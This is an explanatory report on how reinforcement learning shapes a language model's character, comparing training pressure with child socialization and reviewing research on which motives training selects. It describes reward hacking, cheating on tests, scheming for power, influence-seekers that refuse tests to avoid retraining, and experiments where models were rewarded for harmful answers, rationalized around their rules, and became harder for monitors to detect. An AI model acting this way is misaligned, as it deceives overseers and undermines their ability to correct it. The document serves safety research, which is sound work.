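One training process can be stronger than another in several ways. The table compares a child's first ten years with the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's published pipeline as the de facto reference for training reasoning models. Because R1-Zero had no prior character training, we can use its run to measure training pressure but not to determine whether a character survives that pressure.

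| Component | Child | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Number of feedback events | About 438,000 corrections | About 5.3 million scored attempts |
| Consistency | Varies with the adult, the day and the rule | The same checks every time |
| Information per event | A look, a word or an explanation | One or two bits |
| Directness of the change | The child has to notice and interpret the feedback | The algorithm changes the weights |
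| Narrowness of the target | Safety, manners, morals and much else | Correct answers in the right format |

The child's figure is illustrative and assumes ten corrections an hour, twelve hours a day, for ten years. Ten an hour is close to the rate Dahl observed among toddlers, and adults surely correct a nine-year-old less often. But the figure leaves out praise, teasing by other children and everything the child learns from watching people.

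R1-Zero's figure comes from 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The figure is about 12 times the child's total. But the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others on the same question, so one could also count each group of 16 as one event. This gives 332,800 events, which is fewer than the child's total.

The comparison also depends on which of the child's events are counted. If 6% of corrections concern hurting other people, as in Dahl's families, about 26,000 of the child's 438,000 corrections do. But if Byrnes is right that people reward themselves with imagined approval thousands of times a day, a child would get at least 3.65 million such rewards in ten years. A model's large number of attempts therefore does not by itself show that it faces more pressure than a child.

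The difference in consistency is clearer. A fixed checker scores every attempt by the same rules, while nobody knows how many incidents the mothers in Dahl's study missed. Even so, the strength of the feedback on a model's attempt depends on how the other attempts in its group scored.

A child probably gets more information from each correction than a model gets from each score. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At a 1% pass rate, the average is about 0.08 bits. Spread over a 10,000-token attempt, that one-bit maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, compared with Ord's estimate of about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. "Don't hit your brother, you hurt him" identifies the act, the rule and the reason, while a failing score doesn't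 identify which of the 10,000 tokens was the mistake.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this reasoning to R1-Zero. At one bit per attempt, the whole run provided about 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, though the score for correct formatting could add a little. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply roughly 30 trillion bits from pretraining.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning works well with so little information because every bit of reward is about success, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting a web page is irrelevant to any particular task. The post reports that strong gains can appear within ten training steps, which would be practically impossible in pretraining. Ord also acknowledges that success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact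 wording of a hasty online comment is worth little.

The post is explicitly speculative and, for simplicity, assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If it doesn't, the same few bits will train the model to exploit the loophole just as effectively.

The model's training is also more direct than human socialization, since an update doesn't depend on the model accepting anything. But each update is small. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), developers typically use learning rates of around one millionth in reinforcement learning, about a hundredth of those in pretraining.

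R1-Zero's training had a much narrower target than a child's socialization. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, along with a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. Ord suspects that training like this produces deep ability in a few areas and little elsewhere. His example is DeepMind's Atari programs, where learning one game usually interfered with learning another.

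Narrow training could protect a model's character or damage it. Training on programming tasks should put no steady pressure on kindness to a grieving user. But it puts concentrated, consistent pressure on traits that affect how often the model passes tests, such as respect for restrictions and care about side effects.

### How many weights change

Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models and seven training algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same. For R1-Zero the figure was 86%, even after thousands of training steps. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, only 6–15% of the weights were unchanged.

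The weights that changed were spread over nearly all parts of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs from the start, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to the originals and did at least as well on nearly every test. This seemed to show that reinforcement learning needs to change only a small fraction of the network's weights.

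Later work found that much of the effect comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a compact format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the format can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changed. At a millionth per training step, that would take nearly 80 steps in the same direction.

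When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed just as well, but training no longer left weights unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one run on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the float32 weights stayed the same after an update. Reinforcement learning therefore changes almost every weight, but most of them only slightly.

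Reinforcement learning does leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the weights with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36–92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figure for reinforcement learning came from ProRL v2, which Nvidia trained for an unusually long time, so longer runs may leave fewer weights unchanged.

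### KL divergence and forgetting

A change in weights matters only through its effect on behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised training and reinforcement learning by how much each made a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised examples or a pass-or-fail reward, and without a KL penalty. They then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

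With reinforcement learning, the models improved on the new task and did almost as well as before on the old ones. Supervised training could match the improvement, but it made the models substantially worse at the old tasks. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. In an image-recognition experiment small enough to run many times, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Measures of how much the weights had changed predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 34–58% of the variation in the image experiment.

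Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to whose answers a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which are already likely under its current policy. Supervised training can pull it toward answers it would almost never have given. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, a model given supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's usual outputs forgot even less.

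This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill without badly damaging the rest of a model, but weaker evidence about character. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model keeps a promise when breaking it would score better, and the new tasks didn't particularly reward the models for abandoning old skills. Reinforcement learning may find the successful policy nearest to the original model, but if only cheating succeeds, that policy will cheat. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

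### New abilities or existing ones

Another measure is whether a trained model can do anything that it couldn't do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt, the trained models did better than the models they started from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

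An untrained model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, replied with a counterexample. They invented a small programming language based on an old Flash game, so that no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model never succeeded in 128 attempts. Training with pass-or-fail rewards failed because every attempt scored zero, which left nothing to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed before switching to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps after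 the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it suddenly improved and eventually solved the whole family.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model something new if the reward provides a path to it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes evidence that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but it remains unclear to what extent they can learn completely new ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a rough consensus that the result depends on the starting model. Training mostly sharpens what the model can already do, but it may unlock new behavior on tasks at the edge of its ability.

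Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they came from. When the original model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished in time. When it had enough tokens, the trained model was mainly more reliable on problems both could finish. Solving problems beyond the original model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had appeared to solve, and just 3.5% of these results held up.

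These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't establish a limit on what a leading lab could achieve with far more training. The results are also less reassuring about character than about knowledge, because finishing sooner and hesitating less are changes in habit, and character is largely a matter of habit. If a model already cheats once in a hundred attempts, training could make it cheat more often without teaching it how.

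### Why a small change can alter a character

A small adjustment can have a large effect if it acts on something the model already contains. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since the same untrained model scored 88% in a different setup. But the result was similar on a wider set of six mathematics benchmarks, where adjusting 196 numbers raised the average score from 40% to 53%, compared with 55% when every weight could change. Several parts of the network share these numbers, which strengthen or weaken patterns built during pretraining.

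A model's character may be adjustable in a similar way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default Assistant persona to a single direction in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The model's position along this direction is somewhat fragile, and certain prompts or conversations can move it away from the Assistant. Lambert describes similar directions for individual traits, called persona vectors, and warns that fine-tuning can shift a model along them unintentionally. If so, training may be able to change a model's character without rebuilding it.

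A small KL divergence is not much reassurance either, because it is an average over tasks. In the worked example, a model that went from cheating 1% of the time to cheating 99.6% of the time had a divergence of 4.6 from its starting point. If only one task in a thousand offered a chance to cheat, and the model behaved as before on the rest, the average divergence would be less than 0.005, even though the change would be very important to anyone who depended on the model for those tasks.

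In one set of experiments, the simplest updates changed a model's character the most. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes training Qwen models on insecure code using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. An adapter's rank limits how complex a change it can make. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 15.8% of coherent prose responses were misaligned with rank-1 adapters, the simplest kind, compared with 3.1% with rank-64 adapters. Smaller models in the same family showed little broad misalignment at any rank. The training was supervised, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

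## Theories of which motives strong training selects

Developers can use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model, but they can't tell from it what the model will pursue afterward. Researchers have tried to predict that by asking which motives lead to high scores and which ones a model probably starts with. Much of this work consists of blog posts and simplified mathematics, so for now it is most useful for deciding what to test.

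### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that when a computation inside a model leads to behavior that training rewards, training gives that computation more influence over what the model does. The computation can be as simple as a tendency to grab trash whenever it is in view. They use "motivation" to mean a computation that favors whatever actions the model believes will bring about some result, which can be as modest as every opening bracket in a program having a closing one.

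The main example is a coding agent. Its reward for each attempt is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Motives that led to high reward gain influence over how the model behaves in deployment, when people use it for real work. To predict how much influence a motive will gain, one works out what a model with that motive would do and how much those actions would add to the reward.

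Suppose each task has ten tests, one of which expects an incorrect answer. A reward model gives 3 points for a plain, honest summary of the work and 5 for a flattering one that glosses over problems.

| What the model wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, honestly described | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Every test passed | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
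| Long-term power, which requires being deployed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Every test passed and, separately, an impressed reviewer | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The honest motive scores worst because the grader has two flaws. The three lowest-scoring motives tie, so training on these tasks doesn't favor any of them over the others.

Besides reward-seekers, Mallen and Shlegeris describe schemers, which pursue reward only so that they will be deployed and can then get something else, such as power. They call the combination in the last row a kludge, meaning a set of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behavior. The set can include habits and rules as well as goals, and some of its parts may be active only in certain situations.

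These models would behave differently from one another once people started using them. A schemer would probably try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker might act as though it were still in training. A patchwork could do almost anything, including behaving much as it did in training, which Mallen and Shlegeris think is roughly how today's models behave.

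Patchworks are at a disadvantage when a new kind of task appears, because they have no drive suited to it, whereas a reward-seeker can try to work out what the grader rewards. Each new kind of task therefore gives training another chance to strengthen the general motive. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow drive for each may be enough.

The prediction also depends on which motives are likely before training starts. Suppose we treat each motive as a response in the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty. The three points of reward that the honest motive misses then matter more the harder the developer trains, which corresponds to a lower β. Suppose also that honesty starts out a thousand times as common as reward-seeking. With β = 1, the extra reward multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by about 20, and honesty is still 50 times as common. With β = 0.3,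 it multiplies them by about 22,000, and reward-seeking becomes 22 times as common as honesty.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even dangerously capable AIs to reach the maximum reward, so a motive that scores slightly less could survive. They list several other considerations that might favor one motive over another:

- Reward-seeking and scheming are simple, because a single goal covers every task.
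- A great many long-term goals would each lead to scheming, though one commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn.
- Narrow habits are quick, because the model doesn't have to reason its way to them.

Nobody knows how much weight each of these deserves.

Developers can also help training select the honest motive by repairing the grader or changing the instructions. If they told the coding agent to pass every test by any means, a model that simply followed instructions would pass all ten.

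The selection model would be wrong about a training run if a motive that consistently earned less reward kept gaining influence relative to one that earned more, even though the AI tried both often enough for training to compare them. The selection model would also be of little use if the order of the tasks largely determined which motives training selected, which Mallen and Shlegeris consider somewhat plausible. For example, an AI caught cheating early on might never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. Any test of the selection model has to specify the motives in advance, because Mallen and Shlegeris define motivation broadly enough to describe any behavior after the fact.

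### Fitness-seekers

Reward-seeking may be only one of a larger family of motives. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models whose basic aim is to have their current ways of thinking selected, or to achieve something that leads directly to that. One such model might want high reward for the whole attempt, and another might care only about whether training reinforces its current action. An influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, even if that means giving up reward.

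Mallen considers these motives about as plausible as reward-seeking, because each is a single goal that works on every training task. A schemer must also reason that reward is worth having only because it serves some distant end. If that reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

The difference between wanting reward and wanting influence matters when developers test models for bad motives. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker should refuse to do it so that it can keep its influence, and a model with good values should also refuse.

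Developers who respond to a failed test by training the behavior away may therefore end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers. The Iowa researchers could send the mother out of the room, but a developer can't be sure a model believes nobody is grading it.

If a heavily trained model kept following a rule even after developers convinced it that breaking the rule would earn it reward and keep it in use, it would be hard to describe the model as any kind of fitness-seeker. Mallen doesn't expect models to have only one kind of motive, however. A model that mostly wants reward but has some good values might behave well once it thinks training is over, because its desire for reward would then compete less with those values.

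### Reflection after training

The selection model explains how training might produce a motive, but a capable AI might also think about its goals and change them. A LessWrong curator recommended Mallen and Shlegeris's post but named this kind of reflection as its most important gap. Mallen agrees, and has since written that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of what AIs want.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) explains why reward-seeking may be especially unstable. Suppose a model has learned to want high reward and then finds convincing evidence that nobody is scoring its work anymore. Its goal now gives it little guidance. It might behave as if it were still in training, fall back on other drives, or think about what to want and reach a conclusion nobody predicted.

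An ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy of a model to spread to others. That copy could pass the goal on through shared memory files or messages, and it would have a reason to, since more helpers would make success more likely. A copy whose only goal was to finish its current task would have less reason to recruit others.

Much of what people want comes from culture rather than directly from what evolution selected for, and Mallen expects AI motives to change in a similar way once models can think and communicate coherently for long enough. In May 2026, he thought models still tended to become incoherent in very long contexts as errors accumulated. This concern would look exaggerated if groups of models worked together for months with a shared memory and kept their original motives.

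### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained system comes to want. His example is going out for pizza with friends. When you enjoy the first bite, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that seeing your friends will be fun. Few of these thoughts were about reward, so you mostly become more inclined to go out for pizza.

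Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running as it dealt with the trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and a robot that cares about putting trash in the can would not want that. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks a robot that could see its reward button might learn to want the button pressed.

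Turner also argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't care about that above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a program gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors a program that seeks red objects as strongly as one that seeks reward.

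Some theorems prove that a reinforcement learner will eventually find the behavior with the highest reward, but they assume it keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a person can simply never try cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for robots trained from scratch. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so it may think about what the grader will reward early in training, and the updates can strengthen those thoughts. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the essay. He had already allowed that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because such thoughts could be useful in all of those tasks.

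Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. If heavily trained language models consistently made that choice across many kinds of tasks, his prediction would be wrong for them. A model that cheats only on a familiar kind of test would not refute him, because the cheating could be a habit.

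### Why varied tasks might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the point about varied tasks into a simple mathematical model, prompted partly by a real training run in which reward-seeking reasoning had emerged. It divides attempts into those in which the AI reasons about what the grader will reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. The average reward on a task is then:

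average reward = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking reasoning, *s* is the average reward for those attempts, and *h* is the average reward for the others. Training makes reward-seeking more common whenever *s* is greater than *h*, with a push proportional to:

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*s* − *h*)

Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 on average and the others earn 0.4. The push toward reward-seeking is about 0.002 when 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, and 0.05, or 25 times as strong, when half of them are. Reward-seeking therefore spreads slowly at first, while the other 99% of attempts give the AI plenty of practice at the task-specific skill. If that skill catches up before reward-seeking has spread, the difference between *s* and *h* disappears and so does the push.

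Reward-seeking can spread faster when a model trains on more tasks. Suppose half of each push toward reasoning about graders carries over to every other task, while task-specific skills don't carry over. With 100 similar tasks, the push toward reward-seeking on each one is 50.5 times as strong as with a single task (1 + 99 × 0.5), while task-specific skills improve no faster.

In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes for it to become dominant. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log graph. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied tasks gave a similar pattern.

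This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The simulations assume that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The mathematics also assumes that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is probably unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Reading instructions carefully and admitting mistakes might be similarly useful, so varied training could strengthen good habits if graders rewarded them.

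The reasoning would also apply to people. A child with many different teachers may do well by learning to work out what each one likes, but may also learn to study.

Researchers could test the theory by training some copies of a model on a few kinds of tasks and others on many, with the same total number of attempts. If the added variety did not increase reward-seeking, even where reward-seeking scored better and carried over well between tasks, the theory's main prediction would be wrong.

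### How much the starting point matters

A good starting character might keep reward-seeking or cheating from getting established. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), from an AI safety research group, examines this with a policy that chooses among three actions. In each update, the push toward an action is proportional to:

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

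Suppose that in 6% of attempts a model completes a task because it wants to help, in 2% it completes the task because it wants reward, and in the rest it fails. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.08. The push toward helping is 0.06 × 0.92, or about 0.055, while the push toward reward-seeking is about 0.018. Both motives become more frequent as failure becomes rarer, but the more common one grows faster and eventually dominates.

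This differs from the optimum with a KL penalty, where responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds. Geodesic follows the updates step by step, without a penalty, and acknowledges that the details depend on how the mathematics represents the policy. In its simulations, a model that started with mostly good motives and one that started with mostly bad ones had identical success rates throughout training and behaved differently only in new situations.

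When cheating earns more reward, however, starting out mostly honest only delays it. Geodesic considers a model whose honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and whose cheats always work. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly. Once it works honestly in 99% of attempts and cheats in 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now score slightly below average and cheats score well above it, so cheating starts to spread. In the simplified mathematics, cheating always takes over eventually.

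A real training run may stop before that happens, or the model may never try the cheat. Chance matters too, because a few lucky cheats early in training can make two models with the same starting character develop differently. Geodesic's simulations would be a poor guide to real training if a language model's starting traits did not predict which of several equally rewarded traits it ended up with. In 2026, Geodesic believed the field had not yet seriously tested the protective effect of a good start.

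### Why training might reuse a persona

According to the persona selection model, training mostly selects among characters a language model learned to simulate in pretraining. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't need such characters to produce goal-directed behavior. Programs that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. But language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge about people, and Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect training to use it.

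One possibility is that post-training mostly brings out what a model can already do. The evidence is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

The other reason is that adapting a pretrained model's existing machinery should be easier than building a separate system for pursuing goals. The model can already simulate many people pursuing many goals, and post-training requires it to talk like a helpful, knowledgeable person. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

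Shenfeld and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the starting model, which fits this expectation. But two models can give similar answers for different reasons, so similar outputs don't prove that the same persona is producing them.

### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Even if training reuses personas, something else in the network might also have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. It plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong only to the simulated Assistant.

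An intermediate idea is that the model has a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate someone who lies about it, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. This switch would give users a false impression even though neither character had lied.

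Outcome-based reinforcement learning could conceivably produce a similar switch. The model might act as an honest character with users and as a less scrupulous one whenever it encounters a test suite. Training would strengthen the switch as long as cheating passed the tests, and might leave the honest character unchanged.

Marks and colleagues describe some behavior that fits poorly with either extreme. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a conversation, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. In general, they see few signs of consistent goals in text outside conversations, which is evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view.

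In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message reporting the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model liked, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. A neutral simulator should not favor the Assistant's preferences when writing the user's words. Defenders of the operating system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters.

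Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. They think this might happen if developers trained models on tasks very unlike anything a person does, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their informal impression from working with the models is that the persona model did not become worse at predicting behavior.

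Odd mistakes alone don't refute the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues attribute errors such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to the network's limited ability to portray a competent character. Stronger evidence against it would be a model that skillfully pursued the same strange goal in conversations, code and ordinary text, when no character in those texts had any reason to. Repeated failure to find such a goal, even in heavily trained models under unusual conditions, would count against the shoggoth view. The router view would look less likely if researchers could identify personas inside a model and found the same one active both when the model worked honestly and when it cheated.

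### Training beyond human examples

One LessWrong commenter conjectured that training beyond human ability strengthens new circuits at the expense of personas. In the commenter's example, a model's reasoning is about as good as the writing of someone with an IQ of 160, but some of its attempts look more like the work of someone with an IQ of 120, and others 200. The circuits that simulate people should be more active in the ordinary attempts, so rewarding the best attempts would weaken those circuits.

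Another participant expected the new circuits to add mainly skill. This participant thought training would also strengthen some human traits, such as diligence and focus, because a character with those traits is more likely to reason well. They also thought it would weaken failings such as distraction and motivated reasoning (arguing toward a conclusion one already favors).

The point about diligence is plausible, but the one about motivated reasoning depends on the grader. If a model reasons its way to the conclusion that a cheat is acceptable, and the cheat passes the tests, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the cheat. The participant who made these points also worried that strengthening relentless focus might bring terrible goals with it, because the two often go together in fictional AIs.

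A third participant suggested that the model's best attempts might just be lucky versions of its usual ones. Each update would then favor something the existing character could have produced. This would make a sudden break with that character less likely, but many small steps toward unusual attempts could still move a model far from it.

The participant who proposed the IQ example also argued that behaving like a person is different from learning like one. A model might give the answers a kind person would give now but develop differently from that person as it became more intelligent. Another participant replied that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no kind, superintelligent human to imitate either.

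Researchers could look for evidence in models that reason better than people at some tasks. If persona circuits were as active in those models' best attempts as in their ordinary ones, and interfering with the circuits changed both equally, the argument that new circuits displace personas would be much weaker. If training improved the models' reasoning but made them less careful about instructions and side effects, the claim that such training favors a diligent character would be harder to defend.

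## Experiments that reward a model for breaking its character

Researchers can test how well a model's good starting character holds up by rewarding the model for breaking that character's rules. Khursheed and colleagues call this opposing RL, and they applied it to gpt-oss-20b after training the model on their constitutions. One version rewarded harmful answers, which broke the rule about avoiding harm, and the other rewarded cheating on programming tasks, which broke the rule about never gaming an evaluation. They also applied opposing RL to the original gpt-oss-20b for comparison.

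The earlier character training had worked, though unevenly. The character-trained models almost always picked the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. They also cheated less than the original on simple written tasks, but about as often on a benchmark of realistic software problems.

### Harmful answers to disguised requests

The original gpt-oss-20b refuses harmful requests when people make them openly. Khursheed and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite each request in a style that disguised it as a different kind of task. A judging model rewarded full, useful answers to the disguised requests and penalized answers to the same requests in plain form. The model being trained could earn the most reward by refusing harmful requests in ordinary conversation and answering them when they were disguised.

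In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 disguised harmful requests. That comes to 15,360 attempts over 60 steps, far fewer than the 5.3 million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. The researchers then tested the models on 313 new harmful requests. The table gives the share of disguised requests that led to a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
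| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained models, with the constitution also rewarded | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The original model had started at 8%. Character training slowed the change, but by 120 steps it made little difference.

The delay may come partly from how rarely the character-trained models misbehaved at the start. Before the opposing training, the model trained on the plainest constitution gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of disguised requests. If every request were equally likely to draw a harmful answer, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one about 74% of the time for the original model but only 5% for this one, so training had little to reinforce at first. Geodesic's simulations of cheating showed a similar delay.

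The harm rule itself seems to have added little. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on the same plain constitution with that rule removed. It gave just as few harmful answers at first, and its rate rose to 59% after 60 steps, compared with 55–64% for the models with the rule.

For the last row of the table, the constitution judge scored everything except the disguised harmful requests, so the model kept earning reward for its character while it learned to break one rule. This slowed the rise further but did not stop it. It also slowed the original model, which reached 67% after 60 steps instead of 82%, so some of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the character the model already had.

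### Arguing that the rule does not apply

Before answering, the models wrote out reasoning that the judge never saw. After 120 steps, when the character-trained models gave a harmful answer, they had first argued 92% of the time that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. One character-trained model decided that an improvised blade was "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that it could help with a financial crime because nobody would be physically hurt.

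Some of the difference in motivated reasoning may arise because character training taught the models to check their rules. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, they called the request harmful or discussed whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. But among the answers that did either, the character-trained models still narrowed a rule in about 72%, compared with 25% for the original model.

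The training could produce arguments that excuse harmful answers even if no one rewards the arguments directly, because an update that makes a harmful answer more likely also makes the excuse before it more likely. The result is close to the narrowing of rules that AI 2027 imagined.

When Khursheed and colleagues put the constitution in the model's instructions, the rate of harmful answers fell in all 12 of the trained models they tested. Starting the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the constitution also helped in 11 of the 12, compared with a neutral opening. But most of the effect of the opposing training remained in both cases, which suggests that the models had not merely forgotten their rules. They apparently knew the rules and reasoned around them, though the researchers did not look inside the network to see whether the written argument caused the answer.

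A model can reason this way about rules it has just read. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The other four rewarded advice that favored, respectively, the risky option, the safe option, an immediate payoff and a delayed one. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely.

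Howe and Carroll then gave each model written principles telling it to do the opposite of what it had learned. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and a judging model found motivated reasoning more and more often. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs suggested that in a year it might not even need the larger, later payoff. The same thing happened whether training had favored caution or risk, so the motivated reasoning seems to come from a conflict between training and instructions and doesn't require a wish to do harm.

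The main version of this experiment had the model state the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which made rationalizing easy. With stricter instructions, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined over training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on one small model.

Colognese and Ward (September 2026), in *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, instead varied the character, training some models to favor cheating, some to oppose it and some to be neutral. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the anti-cheating models that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning. A model with no objection to cheating has no need to justify it, so this reasoning may be a sign that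 part of the character remains. All three studies also found that misbehavior could become harder for monitors to detect.

In a further experiment, Khursheed and colleagues gave the original gpt-oss-20b requests that opened with the user claiming to be one of its graders. This opening had no effect before training. After 150 training steps that rewarded harmful answers only when the opening was present, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the opening and fewer than 1% without it. Before giving 94% of those harmful answers, the model cited the grader's wishes as a reason to answer.

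This behavior fits the definition of reward-seeking, but the researchers had put the grader in the prompt and rewarded the model for responding to it. The result shows that such a motive is easy to train, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

### Cheating on programming tasks

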